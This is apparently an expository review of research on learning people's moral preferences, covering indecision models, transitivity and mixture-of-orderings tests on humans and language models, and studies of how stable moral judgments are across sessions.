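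*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh et al., 2021) proposed response models with a third answer for people who don't want to choose. In one model, the person declines when the difference between the two options' utilities is below a threshold. In others, the person declines because neither option is desirable enough or because both are very desirable. The learner can therefore infer something about the utilities when a person declines. Under the first model, for instance, the difference is probably small.

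Models like these use each option's overall utility. Flanigan and Si trace indecision to the reasons behind the utilities, and the two approaches can disagree. Suppose someone must choose which of two groups of a thousand strangers to save. Both options are very desirable and their utilities are equal, so a model based on this pattern would treat the choice like the one involving the mother. But no reason favours one group over the other, so in Flanigan and Si's model the person is indifferent.

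### Several priorities in one person

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting their family. Each priority is a complete, transitive ranking of decision rules rather than individual options. A decision rule F specifies what to do in every case that might arise, such as who gets each kidney that becomes available. Priority j gives each rule a utility u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to one.

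Suppose a researcher asks whether the rule should choose y or y′ in case x. To see what a priority implies, hold the rule's decisions in all other cases fixed and change only the decision in x. The priority's preference for y is then

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'})$$

This gap may depend on what the rest of the rule does, and the person answering the question doesn't know that. The model therefore combines the gaps for all possible rules into one number, δ_j. There are several ways to do this, and the examples here use the average. Next, it adds up the evidence for each side separately:

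$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j\max(\delta_j,0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j\max(-\delta_j,0)$$

The total r = s⁺ + s⁻ measures how much is at stake in the choice, and the difference κ = s⁺ − s⁻ measures how clearly the evidence favours y. Two thresholds determine the person's state:

- If r is below τ_r, the person is indifferent.
- If r is at least τ_r but the size of κ is less than τ_κ times r, the person is in conflict.
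- Otherwise the person prefers the side with more evidence.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to saving the larger group and saving their family, each relevant priority has a gap of 1, and both thresholds are 0.25.

| Choice | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Conflict |
| Mother or one stranger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prefers to save the mother |
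| Old sandwich or plastic bag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

The first and last choices have the same κ, so a model that records only the difference can't distinguish them. If the person gave family a weight of 0.7, κ would be 0.4 in the first choice and they would prefer to save their mother.

The gap of 1 for group size comes from one formula for that priority, which counts how often a rule saves the larger group. This formula gives two strangers the same weight against the mother as a thousand. Flanigan and Si point out that a priority stated in words can often be written as more than one reasonable formula, and that the person may not know which one they mean.

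The response model adds noise to these states. With a logistic curve and the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, the person in the first row reports conflict 85% of the time and picks each side about 8% of the time. With a weight of 0.7 on family, they pick their mother 82% of the time and report conflict 18% of the time.

### When this becomes a standard score model

Flanigan and Si prove that their model gives the same answers as a standard score model when both thresholds are zero and every priority is "perfectly separable". Zero thresholds make conflict and indifference impossible. A priority is perfectly separable if its gap for a given case is the same whatever the rule does in other cases.

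With zero thresholds, the probability of choosing y depends only on κ. Subtracting the evidence for y′ from the evidence for y leaves the weighted sum of the gaps, Σ ω_jδ_j. Separability allows each gap to be written as a score for y minus a score for y′. Each option therefore has a total score, the weighted sum of its scores over the priorities, and the probability of choosing y depends on the difference between the two totals. This is the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone model, depending on the noise. The reverse also holds, because any score model is equivalent to a person with one separable priority.

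The feature-based utilities described earlier satisfy the separability condition, with one priority for each feature. For example, someone who favours younger patients can judge A against C without knowing who received last week's kidney. For people with these utilities, a forced choice leaves out only indecision.

### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Other priorities can't be applied one case at a time. Flanigan and Si give three examples. Proportionality requires each group to receive a certain share of the benefits. Egalitarianism requires that nobody receives too little over the long run. Equal treatment requires the rule to make the same decision in cases that differ only in, say, someone's race.

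Their simplest example has two people, a and b, and two goods to hand out. An egalitarian wants each person to get one. Suppose a researcher asks who should get the first good. The egalitarian wants a to get it if the second will go to b, and b to get it if the second will go to a. These two possibilities cancel out exactly, so egalitarianism gives no reason to pick either person. The same is true for the second good.

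Now suppose a is a relative and the person also wants to favour their family, with a weight of 0.1 on family and 0.9 on egalitarianism. The person's answers to both questions will lean towards a, because only the family priority contributes to them. A score model will fit these answers perfectly and predict that the person wants a to receive both goods. By the person's own priorities, a rule that gives a both goods scores 0.10, while a rule that gives each person one good scores 0.95.

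Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way on every question, no learner can infer its weight from comparisons of single cases, even if the learner allows for that priority and has unlimited answers. The result depends on the person treating all possible background rules alike. Someone who assumed that the rest of the rule would resemble current practice might answer differently, and their answers would then give some evidence about how egalitarian they are.

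Proportionality can be misleading in a different way. Suppose the person thinks a should receive 55% of the goods and b 45%. With two goods, the closest split is one each. If the second good goes to b, giving the first to a improves proportionality by 0.6 on Flanigan and Si's measure, which adds up the squared differences from the target shares. If the second good goes to a, giving the first to b improves it by 0.4. Averaged over these two cases, giving the first good to a is better by 0.1. The same holds for the second good, so a score model infers that a should get both, although the person only wants to share them almost equally.

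When someone combines such priorities with ordinary ones, their answers may not fit any set of scores and can even form cycles. A learner with a Bradley–Terry response model would treat the misfit as noise, but the person may be answering carefully and consistently according to priorities the model can't represent.

Asking about whole policies avoids the problem. Zilberstein and colleagues did this in their heart transplant study, so an egalitarian could express a priority for equality directly. The drawback is that such questions are more abstract than a choice between two patients.

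### What happens when people have to choose anyway

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the harm done by forcing undecided people to choose. Each of their 40 simulated people had separable priorities about five features, with random weights. The learner used BALD to choose questions and assumed a Bradley–Terry response model. Both thresholds were 0.25. The simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model when they had a clear preference. When undecided, they tossed a coin, decided by the most important feature that gave a clear answer, or picked the option most similar to themselves.

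The researchers measured the utility lost by using the learned weights to choose among five candidates, as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst choices.

| What undecided people do | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Use the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the learned weights, though often wrong, usually led to the same choice of candidate as the true ones. In the second row, for example, the learner overestimated the weight of the most important feature for 38 of the 40 people. The last column matters more for decisions about kidneys, because one bad choice can kill someone. Like the transplant surgeon's favouritism, the errors in the last row would not average out.

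### Letting people report indecision

In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. One learner used these reports as evidence and another threw them away. For comparison, another group of simulated people always made a choice, with exactly the noise that the learner assumed. The table shows the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The error in the weights is the sum of the absolute errors for the five features and can't exceed 2.

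| Treatment of indecision | Average loss after 25 questions | Error in the weights after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses the reports | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Learner discards the reports | 1.8% | 0.34 |
| People always choose | 1.2% | 0.16 |

Discarding the reports did worst, partly because it wastes questions and biases the sample. The remaining answers all come from choices the person found clear enough to make, and a Bradley–Terry model does not account for this selection.

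The advantage over forced choice is more surprising, since the people who always chose were behaving just as the learner expected. A simplified example suggests why. Suppose the only unknown is how someone divides their weight between family and group size, every division is equally likely, and there is no noise. A person who has to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers reveals only which weight is larger, which is one bit of information. If they can also report conflict, and the threshold is 0.25, a report of conflict shows that the weight on family is between 0.375 and 0.625. The three possible answers give an average of 1.56 bits.

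Flanigan and Si found that it made almost no difference whether people reported conflict and indifference separately or used a single "undecided" answer for both. A learner that had to infer the thresholds did nearly as well as one that was given them. Forced choice did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

These gains come entirely from simulations, in which the simulated people were unusually good at reporting their own indecision. They sometimes confused conflict with a clear preference, but they were never wrong about whether they were indifferent, so each such answer ruled out some weights with certainty. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the "undecided" option to avoid thinking about hard questions. They also note that the benefit may be smaller without active learning, because randomly chosen questions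 would produce fewer informative reports of indecision.

There is better evidence that people feel undecided than that they can report their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or expressing discomfort, in transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation that Keswani, Conitzer and others conducted for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). One participant, choosing between 10 more years of life for a patient with a dependent and 20 more years for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 transcripts, and eight participants showed signs on at least two of their three comparisons.

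Some of these signs are ambiguous, since a person who corrects themselves may just be thinking aloud before reaching a clear answer. Flanigan and Si cite two other studies that offer more direct evidence. Participants in the kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues often declined to choose when given that option, and many people in a study by Rosas and colleagues (2019) reported feeling conflicted about dilemmas that involved sacrificing someone. These results suggest that people will use an option not to choose. To test whether it improves learning, researchers would need to give some participants the option, force others to choose, and compare how well each set of answers predicts later judgments.

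### Asking for the priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities before asking them to compare cases. The person would describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and the learner would turn each priority into a utility function over rules. It would then use the comparisons only to estimate their weights. As the person answers, the learner could ask for their reasons, add any new priorities to its list and reinterpret the earlier answers.

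This could correct the mistake in the proportionality example. A learner told that the person cares about shares would not infer from two answers in favour of a that a should get everything. It still could not estimate the weight of a priority that cancels out on every comparison, which would require questions about whole policies. The person might also name a priority that has little influence on their choices, or leave out an influential one. Flanigan and Si expect people to mention their most important priorities first, but they have not tested this. They also describe translating words into utility functions as a likely source of error, and suggest that the learner could keep several versions of each priority and ask further questions when the versions lead to different decisions.

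## Whether the answers fit a single ordering

Most of the learners described so far treat conflicting answers as mistakes about one ordering. The person might instead rank the options differently from one moment to the next, or have no ordering at all. Asking each question once can't show which explanation is right, because any pattern of answers, including a cycle, could be due to error. Researchers therefore ask the same questions many times and measure choice rates, such as the share of times someone picks A over B.

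### Three versions of the assumption

The claim that a person has an ordering becomes testable once it says something about these rates. Three versions are common:

- **Weak utility:** there is an ordering such that, for every pair, the person picks the higher-ranked option at least half of the time.
- **High certainty:** there is an ordering such that, for every pair, the person picks the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time.
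- **General random utility:** the person draws an ordering at random from some distribution each time they answer. The rate for A over B is then the total probability of the orderings that rank A above B. In other words, the person's choices come from a mixture of orderings.

With three options, weak utility fails only if the majority choices form a cycle. The mixture has a different condition. Each of the six orderings agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". For example, ABC agrees with the first two statements and CBA agrees only with the last. Averaging over any distribution of orderings therefore gives

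$$1 \le P(A>B) + P(B>C) + P(C>A) \le 2$$

Any three rates that satisfy this condition can come from a mixture. The examples below show how the three versions differ.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the cycle | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.80 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.30 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
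| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2.03 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, the majority choices form a cycle, so no single ordering fits. A mixture fits if ABC, BCA and CAB each have a probability of about 0.27 and the other three orderings have about 0.07 each.

The rates in the second row fit the ordering ABC, though only weakly, and they don't fit any mixture of orderings. If A ranks above B in 90% of the orderings a person draws, and B ranks above C in 90%, then both hold in at least 80%, so A must rank above C in at least 80%. But the person picks A over C only half of the time.

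The third row shows the constant-error model with ABC as the true ordering and an error rate of 10%. Someone who uses ABC 90% of the time and its exact reverse the other 10% would have the same three rates. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to check whether the unusual answers tend to occur together.

The last row shows that even someone who almost always follows ABC can fail the mixture test. By the same argument as before, A should rank above C in at least 98% of the orderings, but the figure in that row is slightly lower, at 95%.

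The three versions also differ in how much they rule out. Three rates chosen at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy weak utility 75% of the time, the mixture condition 67% of the time and high certainty 0.6% of the time. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models always satisfy both weak utility and the mixture condition, so a learner that uses either model assumes both.

### Testing people

Researchers can only estimate a person's choice rates from a limited number of answers. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C but picks the higher-ranked option only 60% of the time, and a researcher asks about each pair 20 times. The majority answers still have an 8.5% chance of forming a cycle. A real violation is also easy to miss. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 55% of the time, no single ordering fits, but with 20 answers per pair the majority answers form a cycle only about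 22% of the time.

Partly for this reason, psychologists disagree about older claims that people's preferences are intransitive. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised that study for classifying people with an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the same people using weak utility and the mixture model.

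Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to moral judgments in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. According to Wasson and colleagues, participants saw pairs of vignettes in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers estimated each person's choice rates from repeated trials.

All 28 participants' answers fit both weak utility and the mixture model. A version of weak utility that allowed much less error performed poorly, so these people did not follow one ordering very consistently. A Bayesian model comparison favoured the mixture model.

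The comparison matters because a model that permits almost any answers would pass the same test. For a model that only restricts choice rates, the Bayes factor against an unrestricted model is the posterior probability that the restriction holds, divided by its prior probability. With three options and a uniform prior on the rates, 75% of possible sets of rates satisfy weak utility, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. With seven options, only 0.24% do, so the Bayes factor can reach about 416. In the dissertation *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, Huang (2024) developed an algorithm for calculating Bayes factors with many such restrictions, and reports that people's moral preferences largely satisfy transitivity. This is not independent confirmation, since Huang is also an author of the 2025 study and Regenwetter supervised the dissertation.

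The study is good evidence that some people's moral choices can fit an ordering or a mixture of orderings, but much weaker evidence that nearly everyone's do. Even if the 28 people were a random sample and the test caught every violation, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 10% of the population violating the models. The test would also miss many small violations, as in the 55% example above.

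Another limitation is that a person's judgments could be transitive within each type of task but follow different orderings across tasks. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared direct choices with ratings and with matching, another way of eliciting preferences. In some of its studies, participants judged two options: directly killing one person to save many, and indirectly killing one to save a few. They judged the first option as better more often in matching than in choice or rating.

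A task that allows compromises provides some further evidence of consistency. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) asked people how many civilians a country should sacrifice to save soldiers in a war. Each person answered 21 versions of the dilemma under each of two descriptions, which differed in whether the people at risk were willing participants. Judgments largely satisfied a standard axiom of rational choice that rules out certain cycles. The researchers expected the preference ordering to vary with the description, so this is evidence of an ordering within a context, not across all contexts.

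If the mixture model is right, a learner has to separate its own uncertainty from variation in the ordering the person uses. In the earlier worked example, the learner gave ABC a probability of 0.69 because it had seen only two answers. More answers would normally raise or lower that figure until the learner was nearly certain. But if the person uses ABC on 69% of occasions, more answers will make the learner more certain of the 69% figure. A learner that assumes one ordering will wrongly attribute this variation to carelessness.

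Variation of this kind can also remove most of the advantage of active learning, as it did in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues. The mixture model also doesn't settle what a system should do on the person's behalf. With the rates in the first row of the table, A, B and C each rank first a third of the time, so a hospital that knew the mixture perfectly still couldn't predict which patient the person would choose.

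### Testing language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next one. Wasson and colleagues used these probabilities to obtain choice rates without repeating questions. They labelled two situations 1 and 2, asked the model which was morally worse, and read the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2".

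The situations came from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015), a set of one-sentence descriptions with human ratings of how wrong each act is. In one vignette, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. Wasson and colleagues divided the vignettes into six blocks by severity. Each block had one vignette for each of seven principles, which gives 21 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, so each language model had twelve sets of 21 choice rates.

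To test the mixture model, they listed all 5,040 orderings of the seven principles and used linear programming to check whether any distribution over them would reproduce the 21 rates. The sum condition on triples guarantees a mixture only with five or fewer options, so it is not enough here. The table shows how many of the twelve sets fitted each version.

| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture |
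|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A single ordering therefore fitted most sets, but usually only weakly. Llama 4's one high-certainty set failed the mixture test, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Many of the orderings depended on which situation came first. The researchers compared the two presentation orders for each block and language model. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed either the ranking of the principles or, where no ranking existed, the triples that violated transitivity. In Grok's fourth block, it moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad.

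The position of the options can even produce an ordering. If a language model always picks the situation listed first, and the researcher always lists the principles in the same sequence, the model's choices will pass all three tests and the ordering will be the researcher's list. Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

These results don't show that language models are less consistent than people. The human study estimated rates from a sample of answers, so its tests had to allow for chance. The language models' probabilities were practically exact, so even a very small violation could make a set fail. Wasson and colleagues don't report the numerical tolerance for their mixture test, which could affect borderline cases. They also disabled reasoning before the answer, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

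### How averaging can create an ordering

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each language model's twelve rates for every pair. Four of the five models now satisfied both weak utility and the mixture condition. All four ranked physical care as the worst violation and loyalty as the least bad, and they largely agreed on the order of the principles in between. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its twelve sets had.

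A small example shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Second set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The majority choices in the two sets form cycles in opposite directions, and neither set fits a mixture of orderings. The average of the two sets fits both the single ordering ABC and a mixture, although ABC describes neither set.

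Averaging can also turn sets that each fit an ordering into one that doesn't. In an example from the same paper, one set has rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for these three pairs, which fit ABC. Another has rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fit BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Llama 4 had four sets that fitted an ordering, but in its average, 11 of the 35 possible triples of principles violated transitivity. Averaging can't remove a fit to a mixture in this way, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture, but it can make a mixture fit where none did before.

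Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking appears in their detailed results for both presentation orders of its fourth block. The agreement between language models may also be partly due to the vignettes, because human raters had judged the physical-care violations to be worse than the loyalty violations in every block.

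Research on people can have the same problem. When answers pooled from many respondents, such as those to the Moral Machine, form a clear ranking, that doesn't show that any one respondent holds it. Even one person's data can mislead if a researcher combines answers about different vignettes. Wasson and colleagues cite the study by Regenwetter and colleagues as an example of moral research that aggregates responses, so some of the fit it found for its 28 participants might come from averaging. The study had to estimate choice rates from repeated trials, whereas a language model's probabilities are available for each question.

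### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) started from the opposite possibility, that cycles in a language model's choices come from combining several consistent orderings. They tested seven open-weight language models, whose parameters are public, on four tasks with 50 items each: picking the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task repeatedly, under four versions of the prompt and with the items in both orders.

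The first test was of a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If someone picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, the rate for A over C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models always meet this condition. Rates of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C fail it, although the more frequent choice in each pair still agrees with the order ABC, and a mixture of orderings can also produce these rates.

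Nearly all the language models violated the condition more than sampling error could explain, even within a single prompt and presentation order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues describe these violations as evidence against all random utility models. They use the term for models with fixed utilities and independent noise, so the result does not rule out the general random utility model, in which the whole ordering of a person or language model can change.

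They then fitted a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, which they call components. For each answer, the language model uses component k with probability π_k. It then either tosses a coin, with probability α_k, or follows that component's scores:

$$P(i > j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in component k. Suppose that 70% of the time a language model uses a component in which A scores two units above B, and 30% of the time it uses one in which A scores two units below B. If it chooses between them at random in 20% of its answers under each component, it picks A 62% of the time overall. The fitting is Bayesian, with a prior that favours a small number of important components.

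Chawla and colleagues tested the models' predictions by splitting the pairs into five groups and holding out each group in turn. The mixture usually predicted the choice rates for the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, including one that allowed for coin tosses. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and there was little or none on jokes and city populations.

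The number of components does not reliably show how many sets of values a language model has. On the moral task, the fit for Gemma 4 31B needed one component and the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. But the fit for OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five for city populations, where there is a correct answer. In two of DeepSeek-R1's components for the population task, Denver ranked third out of 50 cities, but in the most important component it ranked 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Their held-out results also weaken the case for extra components, which brought little benefit on jokes and populations even though several language models needed more than one.

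These data also make it hard to tell whether a component is a coherent point of view. The formula treats each answer as coming from a separately selected component, so the fit depends only on how often each item beats each other item, not on whether answers from the same component occur together. Different explanations can produce the same rates, as with the person who sometimes reverses ABC. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could account for some of what looks like several orderings, and that their components lack independent validation.

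They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, using scenarios with one person on each side. Its three components had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. Under the largest, children and pregnant women tend to be saved, and executives and criminals sacrificed. Under the second, doctors, executives and people who cross legally are saved at the expense of children and pregnant women. The smallest has no clear interpretation.

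These percentages are shares of comparisons pooled across respondents, so the data can't show whether an individual's choices come from a mixture. The percentages are compatible with 59% of people always using the first ordering, with every person switching between all three, or with anything in between. Chawla and colleagues ran their held-out test only on language models, so they don't show that the mixture predicts human choices better than a single set of scores.

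### Why the two results differ

Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures fitted fewer sets than single orderings did, while Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture usually predicted choices better than a single ordering. These findings seem to conflict because the Bradley–Terry mixture is itself a general random utility model. Each component implies a distribution over orderings, and a coin toss is equivalent to drawing an ordering uniformly at random. Combining them gives another distribution over orderings, so every set of rates the model predicts passes the mixture test.

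However, one model can predict better than another without fitting the data exactly. For example, the rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 in the second row of the first table fit ABC weakly but fit no mixture. The next table compares the closest predictions each model can make.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | |
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.066 |
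| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.010 |

The mixture's error is less than a sixth of the Bradley–Terry model's, but the mixture still can't match the rates. Weak utility is consistent with these rates because it requires only that A beat C at least half the time. A single Bradley–Terry model is much stricter, because the rates for A over B and B over C fix the rate for A over C. So the "single ordering" that did well in one study was a far more permissive model than the one that did badly in the other.

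This difference is enough to reconcile the results, but pooling probably contributed too. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from all four prompts and both presentation orders together. In the data from Wasson and colleagues, the mixture succeeded on only 13 of 60 separate sets, but it succeeded for four of five language models when sets were combined. Some of the components could therefore reflect different reactions to the wording or position of the options. The violations of strong transitivity persisted within each prompt and presentation order, but Chawla and colleagues do not report fitting the mixture to one condition at a time.

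The effects of the items and the sampling method are harder to assess. One study used seven kinds of moral violation, and the other used 50 items per task. Having more items makes an exact fit harder, so the number of items can't explain why the mixture looked better in the study with 50, though the content of the questions might. Wasson and colleagues read probabilities before any reasoning, whereas Chawla and colleagues sampled finished answers, some of which came after reasoning. The studies also had no language model in common, so comparing their published results can't show whether the questions or the sampling method made the difference.

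A more direct check would be to take groups of seven characters from the Moral Machine task, keep the prompt and presentation order fixed, and apply the exact mixture test, allowing for sampling error. If most groups failed the test, the Bradley–Terry mixture would still be useful for predicting choices, but its components would not be orderings that the language model draws from.

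## How much people's moral answers change over time

Someone who picks patient A one week and patient B the next may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or reacted to something about the occasion, such as the previous question. If they choose between A and B ten times and pick A six times, all three explanations fit that count, but a Bayesian model represents each with a different part of the model. The timing of the answers, which choice rates leave out, can help explain why they differ.

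A slip belongs in the error rate. A change of mind requires utilities that drift, for example by taking a small random step between sessions:

$$u_{t+1}(x) = u_t(x) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, q^2)$$

Each step adds q² to the variance of the learner's estimate, so old answers gradually lose influence. An answer that depends on the occasion requires a response model with context:

$$P(A > B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B)+\gamma z)}}$$

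Here z might be +1 if the previous question was about a patient with children and −1 if it wasn't, and γ is the strength of the effect. If A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's and γ is 1, the person picks A 82% of the time when z is +1 and 38% when z is −1. If both contexts are equally common, the overall rate is 60%. A learner without the extra term would fit this as a weak preference with a lot of noise.

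The order of a person's answers helps to distinguish errors from a change of mind. Suppose the person picked A six times and then B four times. If they always preferred A and erred 40% of the time, that sequence has a probability of 0.0012. If they preferred A at first, switched to B once at some unknown point, and erred 5% of the time, it has a probability of 0.074, about sixty times as high. A scattered sequence such as ABAABABABA is about 700 times as probable under the fixed preference as under the single switch. The constant-error model gives both sequences the same probability because it uses only the number of A and B answers, not their order.

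Researchers have to vary the context deliberately to detect context effects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating questions across sessions, rewording them and randomizing their order. They also warn about "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but have to say something. A standard utility model can't distinguish a non-attitude from a weak preference. In their analysis of feedback on language models, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the removed annotators had different values from the rest. *It's Up to Interpretation* (2026) reports that standard agreement measures can't distinguish shifts in an annotator's emotional state from random noise, though its annotators were language models.

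### Answers a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, though this varied from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Just over half switched sides on at least one dilemma.

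The researchers then brought 241 of these people back for a third round. If someone switches for a reason, the new view should usually last. If they slipped in one of the first two rounds, and neither side was more likely beforehand, the third answer should be equally likely to match either of the first two. According to *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of the study, the changes did not tend to persist. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were also no more likely to change their answers. These results are evidence against reasoned changes of mind as the main cause, at least over two weeks and on familiar dilemmas.

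### Two weeks of kidney questions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The first study described patients by four features. The second used five and showed each repeated comparison twice per session. The researchers analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

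In these studies, response stability is the share of a person's answers to a question that match their more frequent answer. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80% and a response instability of 20%. The table shows the second study's results for the three repeated questions that divided participants.

| Question | Choices for the more popular patient | Average instability | Mean time for usual answer | Mean time for unusual answer |
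|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 14% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Second | 53% | 14% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| Third | 72% | 12% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

In the first question, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B and had two elderly dependents where B had one, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. On three other repeated questions, which nearly everyone answered the same way, instability was 1% or less. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions.

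Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. People took longer over their unusual answers, and when they had to confirm each choice in a window, they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated questions. A better explanation is that these were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that people answered more consistently when the two patients' fitted scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43 on the three divisive questions. This correlation is partly circular, because the fit included the repeated questions, and inconsistent answers to a question pull the two patients' scores together.

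The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often models from the same person's sessions made the same prediction. With random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, these models matched on 80% of all possible comparisons in the second study, while models of different people matched on 73%. As a baseline, the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. The session models for each simulated person matched on only 89% of comparisons, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly.

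The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide, but someone with fixed weights who made random errors would also fall short of an error-free baseline. The comparison between people is also uneven, because those models used all of each person's sessions and so had less estimation error. The difference between how much people agree with themselves and how much they agree with others is therefore probably larger than the seven points measured.

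### "Moral Change or Noise?"

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, according to the paper's extended version (2025). Each had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, and six questions appeared twice in every session. People who return for three sessions may be unusually careful, so the results could understate how unstable people's answers are in general.

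Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across questions. It was lowest on two questions in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher on four questions with more balanced trade-offs. It was also higher when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when the person used many features, and when they took longer to answer. This time the researchers estimated the weights from the non-repeated questions, which avoids the circularity in the earlier study.

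To measure model instability, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They scored agreement with a correction for chance, so if two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores were lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

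The researchers then split participants at the median on both kinds of stability, so "unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important one over time |
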